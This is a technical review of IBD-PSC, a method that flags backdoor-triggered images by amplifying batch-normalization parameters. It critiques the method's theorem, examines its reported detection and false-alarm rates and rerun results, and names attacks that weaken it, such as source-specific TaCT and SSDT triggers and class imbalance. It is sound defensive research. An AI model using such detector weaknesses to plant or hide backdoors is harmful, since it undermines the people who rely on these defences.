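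ResNet-18's skip connections lower the figure of 58 further. These connections add each block's input to the output of its two main convolutional layers. In most blocks the input is added unchanged, but in three it first passes through a small convolution with its own BN layer.

In the order standard code lists them, the last ten BN layers belong to the last four blocks. Eight are on the main path and two are on shortcuts, so no route through the network passes through all ten. The longest route passes through eight and multiplies the signal by 1.5⁸, or about 26, while the route that takes every shortcut passes through two and multiplies it by 2.25. The final signal is a mixture of sixteen such routes with different factors, even if all the stored means and shifts are zero.

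Hou and colleagues measured the features at the end of the network and found that amplifying more layers made them larger and made their size vary more from image to image. They preferred amplifying progressively more layers to amplifying a single layer, which can require a very large factor and behaves differently from one attack to the next.

### Why the uneven growth matters

The detector works only because amplification changes the proportions of the signal as well as its size. If the network just multiplied the whole signal by 58, the logits would grow in proportion, apart from the small constants in the last layer. The winning class would stay the same, and softmax would make the model more confident in it. Clean images would then keep their labels just as triggered ones do, and the detector could not tell them apart.

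An invented example with three classes shows how this can happen. A clean picture of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "aeroplane", which gives a confidence of 0.87 in "cat". Suppose 3 of the 4 points for "cat" come from constants that the network adds for every image, and everything else comes from the picture. Multiplying all the logits by 5 gives 20, 10 and 0, and the confidence rises to almost 1. But if the part from the picture is multiplied by 5 and the constants by only 1.5, the logits become 9.5, 10 and 0. The network now predicts "dog", and its confidence in "cat" falls to 0.38.

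When a trigger adds 8 points to "aeroplane", the logits before amplification are 4, 2 and 8, and the model labels the picture "aeroplane" with a confidence of 0.98. The same uneven amplification changes the logits to 9.5, 10 and 40. The label stays the same, and the confidence rises.

The features of real images behave in a broadly similar way. Hou and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a BadNets model with t-SNE, a method that draws a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data. Amplification moved the clean images further across the map than the triggered ones. Distances on such maps are only a rough guide, but this result is consistent with the model's drop in confidence on clean images.

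In the invented example, the triggered picture keeps its label because the trigger contributes a lot to the target class and that contribution grows with the signal. With a weaker trigger, the label could change. Hou and colleagues expect triggered images to keep their label for a different reason, which depends on how widely the features of the target class are spread.

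## The theorem behind the method and how far it reaches

Hou and colleagues argue that a backdoor spreads the features of the target class more widely than those of any other class, so very large features end up in the target class. They put this argument into a theorem, which they present in their paper's introduction as proof that, under some classical assumptions, some scaling factor will expose the backdoor in every attacked model. They claim less in *To AC*, their replies to the paper's reviewers, where they write that "our paper is not theory-oriented" and that they included the theorem only to argue that the effect is no accident.

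### What the theorem states

Take any one BN layer and write *b* for its output on a given input. This output, the feature, is a list of numbers, and its norm ‖b‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Write R(b) for the label that the remaining layers give to *b*, and *t* for the target class. The theorem assumes that the model has a backdoor and that *b* follows a mixture of Gaussians, which means that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around their own mean. It then makes two statements:

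1. Amplifying the layer's γ and β can make the norm of the amplified feature b̃ as large as one likes.
2. There is a constant M > 0, the same for every input, such that R(b̃) = t whenever ‖b̃‖ > M, even if R(b) ≠ t.

The first statement holds because amplification by a factor ω multiplies the layer's whole output by ω. The norm becomes ω‖b‖, which grows without limit as ω increases unless *b* is zero. The argument depends on the second statement.

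The theorem applies to clean and triggered inputs alike, so one reviewer asked how it could help tell them apart. Hou and colleagues answered that scaling changes the predicted label only for clean inputs. For a clean image of a cat, the prediction changes from "cat" to "aeroplane", so the confidence in "cat" falls. If the image contains the trigger patch, the model already predicts "aeroplane" before scaling, so the confidence in its original label doesn't fall.

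### The proof

Let Γ_c be the mean of the Gaussian for class *c* and s_c its standard deviation, which is the same in every direction. All classes are equally common. The proof treats the rest of the network as a rule that assigns each feature to the class whose Gaussian is densest at that point.

1. The trigger is a small change to the image, so a first-order approximation gives its effect: the feature shifts by the trigger multiplied by the gradient of the layer's output.
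2. The attack has to work on every input. Wherever the feature starts, the target class must therefore be denser than any other class *c* at the place where the shifted feature lands.
3. Write *b* for the shifted feature and B_c for the constant in front of each Gaussian. Taking logarithms turns the requirement into

   ‖b − Γ_c‖² / (2s_c²) − ‖b − Γ_t‖² / (2s_t²) + log(B_t / B_c) > 0

4. When *b* is large, the term in ‖b‖² outweighs the others. Its coefficient is 1/(2s_c²) − 1/(2s_t²). If the inequality is to hold for all features, or at least for most of them, this coefficient must be positive. The target class must then have a larger variance than any other class.
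5. The same inequality decides the label of an amplified feature. Because the coefficient is positive, the inequality holds for every feature with a large enough norm, and solving the quadratic gives M.

Hou and colleagues' intuition is that in a mixture of Gaussians, the most remote points come from the Gaussian with the largest variance. They add that amplification does not move the Gaussians, because they describe what the model learned in training. The later layers still apply the old boundaries to the enlarged feature.

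### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the feature is a single number *x*. The clean class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and both are equally common. The clean class is denser where

x²/2 − (x − 3)²/8 < log 2

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 4.85 < 0, which holds between about −3.42 and 1.42. The target class wins to the right of 1.42 because its mean is close. It also wins to the left of −3.42, even though the clean mean is nearer, because its standard deviation is larger. For example, a feature at −4 is 4 clean standard deviations from the clean mean but only 3.5 target standard deviations from the target mean.

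M is therefore about 3.42 here. A clean feature at −1 changes its label once the factor exceeds this value, and the model's confidence in the clean class falls as follows.

| Factor | Feature | Confidence in the clean class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.02 |

A triggered input with a feature at 4 and a clean input of the target class with a feature at 3 both stay in the target class at every factor above 1.

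M depends heavily on how much wider the target class is. If its standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 2, the left boundary moves from −3.42 to about −30, and the feature at −1 must be multiplied by about 30 to reach it. If the two standard deviations are equal, the target class wins only above 1.5, and scaling a negative feature never changes its label. The proof's conclusion is that the target class is wider, with no bound on how much, so it gives no reason to expect the detector's amplification to reach M.

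The theorem gives no guarantee below M, even for triggered inputs. For example, if the clean mean is moved to 10 and the target mean to 7, with the original standard deviations, the prediction is the clean class between about 8.58 and 13.42 and the target class elsewhere. A triggered input at 7 is then classified as the target class before scaling, as the clean class at a factor of 1.5 (10.5), and as the target class again at a factor of 2 (14).

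### Does a backdoor have to widen the target class?

The fourth step of the proof is the weakest. Taken literally, it requires the target class to be densest at every point of the feature space, which would make the model label every clean input "aeroplane" too. Hou and colleagues therefore require this only in "most" of the feature space. But real features occupy a small part of that space, and an attack succeeds as long as the triggered inputs fall in a region the model labels "aeroplane".

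A second example shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail when the variances are equal. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, the clean mean is 0, the target mean is 10, and the trigger adds 10 to every feature. The boundary is at 5. A triggered input misses the target class only if its clean feature was below −5, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, so the attack almost always succeeds. But any amplification moves a clean feature at −1 further from the boundary.

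The reviewer also questioned the assumption that triggers are small. The proof requires the trigger's norm to be far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hou and colleagues replied that this holds in practice because triggers are either sparse, like the BadNets patch, or faint, like WaNet's warp. This is wrong for the patch, which has a norm of 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6, if it changes each of the 27 colour values in its nine pixels by 0.5. BATT's rotation isn't sparse, because it changes pixels all over the image.

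The reviewer next objected that the proof treats a triggered input as the image plus a fixed trigger *t*, whereas many attacks use a different trigger for each image. Hou and colleagues accepted this and let the trigger depend on the image. They argued that it contributes so little that the inequality for triggered features also holds for clean ones, apart from a negligible term. This brings back the problem with the fourth step, because if the inequality holds for nearly all clean features, the model must assign nearly all clean inputs to the target class.

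There is still some reason to expect a wider target class, because it combines two kinds of training image. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the class "aeroplane" contains roughly equal numbers of real aeroplanes and triggered images of other things. If these form two clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4 apart, the whole class has a standard deviation of about 2.2 along the line between them. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the target class splits into two clusters near the end of the network. A defence in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) relies on this split. It divides each class's features into two groups and lists the class as a possible target if two Gaussians fit them much better than one.

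However, if the target class is wide because it has two clusters, the theorem's conclusion about distant points no longer follows, because the theorem assumes one Gaussian per class. A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.2 stays relatively dense far from its mean, but two clusters that each have a standard deviation of 1 thin out as fast as any other class.

### Neural collapse

The reviewer pointed out that one could make the same claim about a model without a backdoor, since enough amplification would send every input to the same class. Hou and colleagues replied that nobody controls which class that would be. They also appealed to neural collapse, in which, late in training, the features of each class contract towards their mean and the class means settle at equal distances from one another. All classes then have nearly the same variance, so none is clearly the widest. In their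 view, amplifying a clean model would be an inefficient and unstable way to steer its predictions.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) measures whether backdoors disturb this pattern. One metric compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between class means.

- On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference between clean and backdoored models.
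- On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the measure was 0.892 for the clean model and 0.883 with 5% of the data poisoned.
- On the GTSRB traffic signs, it rose from 0.157 for the clean model to 1.35 with 5% poisoned and 5.06 with 20% poisoned.

The backdoor thus clearly increased the spread on only one of three datasets, and that dataset was not CIFAR-10, where Hou and colleagues observed scaling consistency. The measure averages over all classes, so it can't show whether the target class became wider. Testing this would require a separate variance for each class, which neither group reports.

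On CIFAR-10, Gu, Javidi and colleagues also found that the target class's mean feature and last-layer weights had consistently smaller norms than those of the other classes. Smaller weights generally make a class's logit grow more slowly as the features grow, so if anything, the target class is at a disadvantage when a defender amplifies the model.

### What the later layers do with very large features

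The proof also assumes that the later layers still follow the Gaussian rule for features far outside the training range. The reviewer doubted that the final prediction reveals which class is most probable at an intermediate layer. Hou and colleagues answered that inputs sorted by their final label will form the same groups at the earlier layer. This establishes where the features of each class lie, but not what the later layers do with a feature many times larger than any in the training set.

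In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem on this question for networks built from ReLUs, convolutions, pooling and skip connections. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

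Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes linearly with the factor. As the factor grows further, the network comes to predict the class whose logit rises fastest, and its confidence in that class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in such a region.

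They note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Amplified features have no such limit. The layers after the amplified one are themselves a ReLU network, since batch normalization with stored statistics is only a multiplication and an addition. The theorem therefore suits parameter scaling better than pixel scaling.

The theorems of Hou and colleagues and of Hein and colleagues both lead to a single winning class for each input, but in the second theorem the winner can depend on the input's direction. Suppose that along the direction of a cat picture, the logits for "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane" rise by 3, 1 and 2 for each unit of scaling. "Cat" wins, and the model becomes more confident in this correct label as the scaling increases, so the detector would flag a clean image.

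A ReLU network can have one class that wins in all directions. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes one way to build such a network, by deliberately adding an extra class that dominates all the original ones far from the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether a backdoor gives the target class the same role. In some of Hou and colleagues' tests on single layers, even a scaling factor of 100,000 left more than two thirds of clean images outside the target class.

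### Attacks that the proof does not cover

The second step of the proof requires a single target class to which the model assigns every triggered input. An all-to-all attack has no such class, so the proof does not show that one class is wider than all the others. *FLARE* (2024) reports a related problem with many methods for cleaning training data, which assume that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features. That assumption does not always hold in all-to-all and untargeted attacks.

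TaCT's trigger works only on inputs from chosen source classes, which violates the requirement that the trigger work on every input. Hou and colleagues' detector still reached an AUROC of 0.986 against TaCT, but this proof can't explain that result.

### False alarms on clean images of the target class

If amplification sends every input to "aeroplane", a clean picture of an aeroplane keeps its predicted label, as does a picture of a ship with the trigger patch. The theorem therefore predicts that the detector will flag clean images of the target class, which is why the reviewer asked for false positive rates by class. Hou and colleagues published the following rates for CIFAR-10. They include results for PhysicalBA, a patch attack that also applies spatial transformations to the poisoned images so that the trigger works in physical scenes.

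| Attack | Clean images of the target class flagged | Clean images of other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| SRA | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| BATT | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| PhysicalBA | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| ISSBA | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 69.2% | 8.2% |

Only WaNet comes close to the prediction. With Blend and ISSBA, the false-alarm rate is higher for the target class than for the others, as predicted (7 and 28 times as high, respectively), but the detector still flags fewer than one in five target-class images. With BadNets, SRA and BATT, the target class has fewer false alarms than the other classes. BadNets should have been the easiest case for the theorem, because its one fixed patch works on practically every image.

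These errors can vary widely between classes, which an average over all classes doesn't show. The WaNet rates average about 14% if the ten classes are equally common, but about seven in ten aeroplane pictures submitted to that model would be refused.

Hou and colleagues conclude that their detector separates clean from triggered images whether or not the clean images belong to the target class. They support this with plots for BadNets, Blend, BATT and Adap-Patch, but include no plot for WaNet, for which the conclusion is plainly false.

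Some of the figures also changed between the replies to reviewers and the published paper. In *To AC*, the rate for the target class under BATT was 59.3%, compared with 0.9% in print. The figure for the label-only version of the detector changed even more. Under BadNets, it flagged 87.7% of the target-class images in the replies and 0.4% in print. The published paper does not explain the changes.

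If 87.7% is right, most clean aeroplanes kept their label in the amplified BadNets model and only the model's confidence fell, which fits the theorem fairly well. The theorem does not predict the 0.4% figure, which would mean that almost all of them changed to another class. The published figures are later, so they should presumably take precedence, but settling the matter would require rerunning the experiment.

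### Where the clean images go instead

Hou and colleagues plotted the average logits that the amplified copies gave to 30 clean images of the target class under several attacks, and the results support the published figures. The copies consistently raised the logit of one wrong class. This class was one that is hard for the model to learn, such as "cat", on which the model's accuracy is below 90%, compared with about 94% overall.

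Hou and colleagues call this unexpected and leave the mechanism to future work. They had suggested the opposite in their replies to reviewers, where they proposed that amplification moves these images to "short-cut" classes that are easier to predict.

The drift doesn't strictly refute the theorem. As the one-dimensional example with means at 10 and 7 shows, an input can leave the target class at a moderate factor and return at a larger one. With enough amplification, the aeroplanes that were reclassified as cats might return to the aeroplane class. If so, the detector would be working below M, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Its low false alarm rates for the target class under BadNets would depend on staying below M, since beyond M it would flag every clean aeroplane.

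The theorem is also not needed to explain why clean images of other classes lose their labels, since their confidence fell even in the amplified model without a backdoor, which has no target class. The dropout experiments on BadNets and WaNet did show a pull towards the target class in some backdoored models, so the theorem may describe a real tendency whose strength varies between attacks.

Hou and colleagues tried to train a backdoored model that would give triggered images their true labels under amplification, but the backdoor failed to form. They take this as further support for the theorem, since amplification should send every input to the target class. A simpler explanation is that the amplified and original models share weights, so this training pushes triggered images towards their true labels while the rest of the training pushes them towards the target class.

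The theorem can't explain the BadNets result, which depends on a difference between a real aeroplane and a patched ship, because the original model gives both the same label and the theorem considers nothing else. As in the earlier example with logits, the patch may add much more to the "aeroplane" logit than the features of a real aeroplane do. This would also fit WaNet's high false alarm rate if its warp adds little more than those features do, but Hou and colleagues did not compare the two contributions.

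## Detection rates, false alarms and running cost

The theorem does not predict a detection rate, so the evidence for IBD-PSC comes from experiments. Hou and colleagues tested it against thirteen attacks, mostly on ResNet-18, and its average AUROC was above 0.96 on each of three image datasets. Later tests gave similar scores for many attacks but much lower scores for a few, and one independent group measured far more false alarms.

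### The original comparison

Hou and colleagues compared IBD-PSC with STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo. TeCo corrupts an image in several ways and at increasing strength, then flags the image if the model withstands some kinds of corruption much better than others.

The tests covered seven attacks on all three datasets: BadNets, Blend, PhysicalBA, WaNet, ISSBA, the rotation version of BATT, and IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives the average AUROC across the seven attacks, recalculated from the individual scores.

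| Detector | CIFAR-10 | 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.874 | 0.747 |
| TeCo | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| STRIP | 0.645 | 0.667 |

On the GTSRB traffic signs, IBD-PSC averaged 0.965 and TeCo 0.905.

The recalculation matters because several printed averages don't match the scores beside them. For IBD-PSC the differences are trivial (its averages are printed as 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on GTSRB and 0.990 on the ImageNet subset). But SCALE-UP's CIFAR-10 average is printed as 0.731, when its seven scores average 0.874. The correct figure reduces IBD-PSC's lead over SCALE-UP from 0.26 to 0.12. The ImageNet results probably contain a copying error too, since STRIP and SCALE-UP have identical AUROC and F1 scores against WaNet.

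IBD-PSC still had the highest AUROC against all seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. Its main advantage was consistency. TeCo scored 0.998 against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but only 0.675 against Blend, while IBD-PSC's lowest AUROC on any dataset was 0.940, for PhysicalBA on GTSRB. IBD-PSC's lowest F1 score was 0.833, for Blend on the ImageNet subset. The AUROC there was 0.989, so the detector ranked the images almost perfectly, but a threshold other than the fixed 0.9 would have separated them better.

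Hou and colleagues tested the other six attacks only on CIFAR-10. NARCISSUS, like the label-consistent attack, leaves correct labels on its poisoned images, and BPP requires control of the training process.

| Attack | IBD-PSC | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.980 | 0.943 (SCALE-UP) |
| NARCISSUS | 0.939 | 0.952 (STRIP) |
| TaCT | 0.986 | 1.000 (TeCo) |
| BPP | 0.990 | 0.992 (TeCo) |
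| SRA | 0.976 | 0.933 (TeCo) |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.947 (TeCo) |

IBD-PSC came second three times here, each time by a small margin. The SRA result is useful because the attacker edits the weights directly, so the detector can't be relying on an effect specific to training on poisoned images.

The choice of network architecture made little difference. With two others, PreActResNet18 and MobileNet, AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.989 across four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

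### Fewer poisoned images

Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the training images. Poisoning fewer might weaken the link between the trigger and the target class and make the backdoor harder to detect. Hou and colleagues therefore repeated three attacks on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates as low as 0.5%, or 250 images.

At poisoning rates between 2% and 10%, AUROC stayed at 0.985 or above for BadNets and BATT, and between 0.966 and 0.984 for WaNet. (The main text lists all the scores as above 0.98, but the paper's appendix contradicts this.) At a rate of 0.5%, AUROC was 0.955 for BadNets and 0.913 for BATT. Both attacks still succeeded on more than 96% of triggered images, so a lower poisoning rate helps the attacker a little.

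The WaNet result at 0.5% is hard to interpret. The attack almost failed, with a success rate of 3.9%, and Hou and colleagues removed the triggered images that didn't reach the target class. That would leave about 350 of the 9,000 test images from outside the target class. For these they report a true positive rate of 0.791, a false positive rate of 0.864 and an AUROC of 0.936.

These three numbers can't all be right. Every triggered image the detector misses scores below every clean image it flags. If it misses 20.9% of triggered images and flags 86.4% of clean ones, the clean image scores higher in at least 0.209 × 0.864, or 18%, of all pairs of one triggered and one clean image, so AUROC can't exceed 0.82.

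The F1 score of 0.927 doesn't fit either, because a detector that catches 79.1% of triggered images can't have an F1 above 0.883. An F1 of 0.927 would fit if 0.864 were really the true positive rate and the detector raised almost no false alarms, but that is only a guess, and this entry is best ignored. TeCo had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test.

### Later tests by other researchers

*TED++* presents a rival detector that compares an image's path through the layers with the paths of clean images. Two of its five authors were also among the six who wrote IBD-PSC, so its tests of IBD-PSC are not fully independent. They ran IBD-PSC on ResNet-18 against nine attacks, including three that Hou and colleagues hadn't tried: Adaptive-Blend, Trojan, and SSDT, whose trigger varies from image to image and works only on images from chosen source classes.

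| Attack | Original AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Rerun, CIFAR-10 | Rerun, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.912 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.886 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| TaCT | 0.986 | 0.834 | 0.488 |
| Trojan | not tested | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| Adaptive-Blend | not tested | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| SSDT | not tested | 0.485 | 0.531 |

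The rerun averages are 0.888 on CIFAR-10 and 0.837 on GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, the average across four attacks is 0.821. SSDT scored 0.335 there, and the other three scored above 0.95.

Much of the drop comes from the two source-specific attacks, TaCT and SSDT. Without them, the averages rise to 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.931 on GTSRB. A source-specific backdoor has to recognise the original class as well as the trigger, so the target label depends partly on ordinary features, which amplification disrupts. This would explain the failures, but not why Hou and colleagues got 0.986 for TaCT with the same dataset and network design. The two groups may have chosen different source classes, or treated triggered images from the other classes differently when scoring.

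The Adap-Patch result in the CIFAR-10 rerun may have a simpler explanation. The attack succeeded on only 87% of triggered images, and if the other 13% stayed in the test, they would count as misses even though the backdoor had not worked on them. On GTSRB, where Adap-Patch succeeded almost every time, the detector's AUROC was 0.971.

The reruns also confirm that the threshold doesn't transfer well between datasets and attacks. For Blend on GTSRB, AUROC was 0.912 but F1 was only 0.361, and for Adaptive-Blend, AUROC was 0.864 and F1 was 0.094. The defence ranked triggered images above clean ones fairly well, but at the 0.9 threshold it must have either missed most triggered images or flagged many clean ones. A defender with no triggered images could not discover this or choose a better threshold.

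*TED++* averaged 0.967 on CIFAR-10, well ahead of IBD-PSC. But IBD-PSC scored higher on five of the nine attacks, so a defender who expects ordinary all-to-one backdoors would have little reason to switch from IBD-PSC to TED++.

*RPP* reports a fully independent test of IBD-PSC. The paper's own detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's probabilities change. The test used PreActResNet18 and looked for triggered images in CIFAR-10 training data, with ten attacks and varying class sizes. In the unbalanced versions, nine of the ten classes were equally small and the attacker's target class was up to 200 times as large. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual results for IBD-PSC.

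| Largest class ÷ smallest class | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 91.3% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 62.7% | 19.2% |
| 200 | 43.2% | 24.2% |

Even with balanced classes, the detector flagged about one clean image in ten. Its lowest detection rate was 69.0%, against Sleeper Agent, an attack that keeps correct labels on its poisoned images, and its highest false positive rate was 24.7%, against NARCISSUS. The *RPP* detector did only slightly better on the balanced data, catching 94.9% of triggered images and flagging 9.1% of clean ones. SCALE-UP caught 79.3% of triggered images and flagged 21.2% of clean ones.

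The decline with class imbalance is steep, and part of the cause may be how IBD-PSC chooses the number of layers to amplify. A model trained on very unequal classes already misclassifies many images from the small classes. If the defender's 100 clean images include enough of these, the error rate passes 60% after fewer layers are amplified than usual, and the altered copies are then too close to the original model to separate clean from triggered images. *RPP* attributes the decline to overfitting and a bias in the logits towards the large class, but tests neither explanation.

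*RPP* wrongly describes IBD-PSC as using "maximum margin statistics", which casts some doubt on the paper's implementation, although the researchers say they used official code wherever it was available. *TED++* wrongly says that IBD-PSC measures inconsistency by entropy, but the scores *TED++* reports for BadNets, Blend and WaNet nearly match the originals, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the code.

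### False alarms when triggers are rare

A defender who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If it has none, every flag is a false alarm. Hou and colleagues measured how often this happens by training five clean models on each dataset. The detector flagged 2.1% to 3.0% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6.1% to 7.0% on GTSRB, and 0.3% to 0.4% on the ImageNet subset.

Hou and colleagues attribute the high rate on GTSRB to overfitting, as Guo and colleagues did for SCALE-UP. They add that real data usually resembles ImageNet more than GTSRB. This is reasonable for photographs in general, but it offers little reassurance to someone building a system that reads road signs.

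A rate of 2.5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often triggers occur. Suppose that one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and that the detector catches 96% of triggered inputs. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 carry a trigger, and the detector flags 96 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags about 25,000 of them.

Only 96 of some 25,100 flags are correct, or about 0.4%. A person reviewing the flagged inputs would look at about 260 clean ones for every triggered one. At the ImageNet false positive rate of 0.33%, about 2.8% of flags would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct.

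The published F1 scores apply to a very different situation, in which triggers are common. With a 96% detection rate and a 2.5% false alarm rate, an F1 of 0.96 requires about 38% of all inputs to carry a trigger. AUROC isn't enough to judge a defence either, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, and a defender who expects triggers to be rare can use only the strictest ones.

The filter can still be useful. Refusing 2.5% of inputs may be acceptable if a user can take another photograph, and an attacker who needs many attempts will fail at most of them. But a single flag is very weak evidence of an attack. False alarms can also fall mainly on one class, as with the clean aeroplanes in the WaNet model.

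Hou and colleagues, *RPP* and *TED++* all used standard datasets and backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves, rather than deployed systems. They therefore report no false alarm rate for real users' inputs, which are likely to be more varied than a test set drawn from the same source as the training data.

### Memory and time

Hou and colleagues express the cost of running the five altered copies as a product:

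memory with the defence × time with the defence = 5 × memory without it × time without it

A defender can hold all five copies in memory and run them at once, or load them one after another and wait about five times as long. The formula leaves out the original model's prediction, so the total is six predictions instead of one.

In their timing test, Hou and colleagues ran the scaled copies of the model in parallel on different machines. They found that IBD-PSC added negligible delay and was at least as fast as the other detectors. They call these conditions ideal, and a defender with one busy graphics card should expect a noticeable slowdown. SCALE-UP can run its extra predictions as one batch because they all use the same model.

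The copies need no extra disk space, because the defender can store only the original model and recreate them by multiplication. They could probably also take up much less memory than the formula suggests, because they differ from the original only in γ and β. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, of which only 9,600 are values of γ and β, so five complete sets would add less than half a percent to the model.

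Some of the computation is also redundant. When the copies amplify the last 10 to 14 of the 20 BN layers, the first six are the same in every copy and in the original model, so a program could run that part of the network once and reuse the result. Hou and colleagues don't discuss either saving and leave reducing the overhead to future work.

The preparation takes little compute. A search that stops at ten layers runs 100 images through each of ten altered models, or 1,000 predictions in total.

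### Cleaning training data

A defender can also use IBD-PSC to find triggered images in a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data in the usual way, runs the detector on every training image, deletes the flagged ones and trains a new model on the rest. The method then loses one of its advantages, because the defender must be able to train models.

Hou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 triggered images among the 50,000. It found all of them for each of three attacks, BadNets, WaNet and BATT. Cognitive distillation, an earlier method that looks for images the model can recognise from very little information, found 89.5%, 30.3% and 40.3% respectively.

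| Attack | Images removed | Of these, clean | Accuracy before | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7,985 | 2,985 | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 9,119 | 4,119 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 0.2% |
| BATT | 8,536 | 3,536 | 93.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% |

The backdoors were gone, but the new models were 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points less accurate. Hou and colleagues report false positive rates between 6.6% and 8.1%, although they describe the rate as close to zero.

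Rare triggers are less of a problem when cleaning training data than in a deployed filter. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, so more than half of the deleted images carried a trigger. If the set had contained only 50 triggered images, under 2% of the deletions would have been correct at the same false positive rate. But a false alarm here removes one training image instead of turning away a user.

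*FLARE*, which shares its lead authors with IBD-PSC, repeated the experiment with eight all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector caught at least 99.98% of triggered images under each attack and flagged between 0.03% and 10% of clean ones. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 0.7% of the time.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. For SIBA, which uses a sparse and faint trigger, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.9%. For BadNets, it fell by only half a percentage point, compared with 3.6 points in the earlier experiment, even though the detector deleted nearly as many clean images. The difference between the two experiments probably comes from how the models were retrained.

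When the training data contained no triggers, IBD-PSC flagged 1.3% of CIFAR-10 and 0.05% of Tiny ImageNet, whereas SCALE-UP flagged 31.4% and 4.6%. A defender who uses IBD-PSC to clean a harmless dataset as a precaution therefore loses little data.

The detector missed more triggered images on Tiny ImageNet, even for all-to-one attacks. It caught 98% of them for BadNets and 96.6% for WaNet, but only 82.7% for Trojan. With 10% of the 100,000 training images poisoned, about 1,700 Trojan images would remain in the supposedly clean set, which may well be enough to plant the backdoor again.

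## Where the detectors assume a backdoor sits, and what layer tests show

IBD-PSC usually amplifies only the later part of a network, so it should work best when the trigger has its effect there. Hou and colleagues tested this choice by amplifying other layers. Amplifying the later layers detected backdoored inputs most reliably, but these experiments can't show which part of the network stores the backdoor.

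### The assumptions behind the design

The detector relies on four assumptions:

- The model has overlearned the trigger, so its response to a triggered image survives damage to the rest of the network. The high threshold of 0.9 depends on this.
- The trigger shows in the later layers. Hou and colleagues cite earlier findings that triggers, especially elaborate ones, often appear as complicated features in deep layers. They also cite the common view that these layers affect the output most directly. The detector therefore starts at the last BN layer and works backwards.
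- Strong learned parameters carry the trigger's signal. Amplification multiplies whatever a channel already contributes, so a strong response pulls further ahead of the others, while a weak one may not. Hou and colleagues don't state this assumption, but it lets them apply one factor to every channel without searching for the channels that respond to the trigger.
- The backdoor gives one class a very wide region of the feature space. This comes from the theorem, and it is why the detector can score every input in the same way without knowing the target class.

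Some evidence suggests that the stable predictions come from the backdoor itself and not from a peculiarity of one class. Hou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target. The average AUROC was above 0.96 for each attack, and the standard deviation across target classes was generally below 0.02. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) also attributes the stable predictions to overlearning, but finds them only in attacks with a single target class.

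### Amplifying one layer

The theorem concerns a single BN layer, so Hou and colleagues tried amplifying one layer at a time. They scaled up γ and β in layer 1, 5 or 15 (counting from the input) of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and measured the share of clean images that the model assigned to the target class.

| Layer | Factor | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 96.8% | 10.5% | 62.9% | 0% |
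| 5 | 5 | 92.4% | 93.3% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 11.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 76.8% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.44% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 15 | 100,000 | 29.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

No single layer works for every attack. Scaling layer 1's parameters by 5 makes the model assign nearly all clean images to the target class under BadNets, but none under Adap-Patch. Scaling layer 15 by the same factor works much better on Adap-Patch but fails on BadNets.

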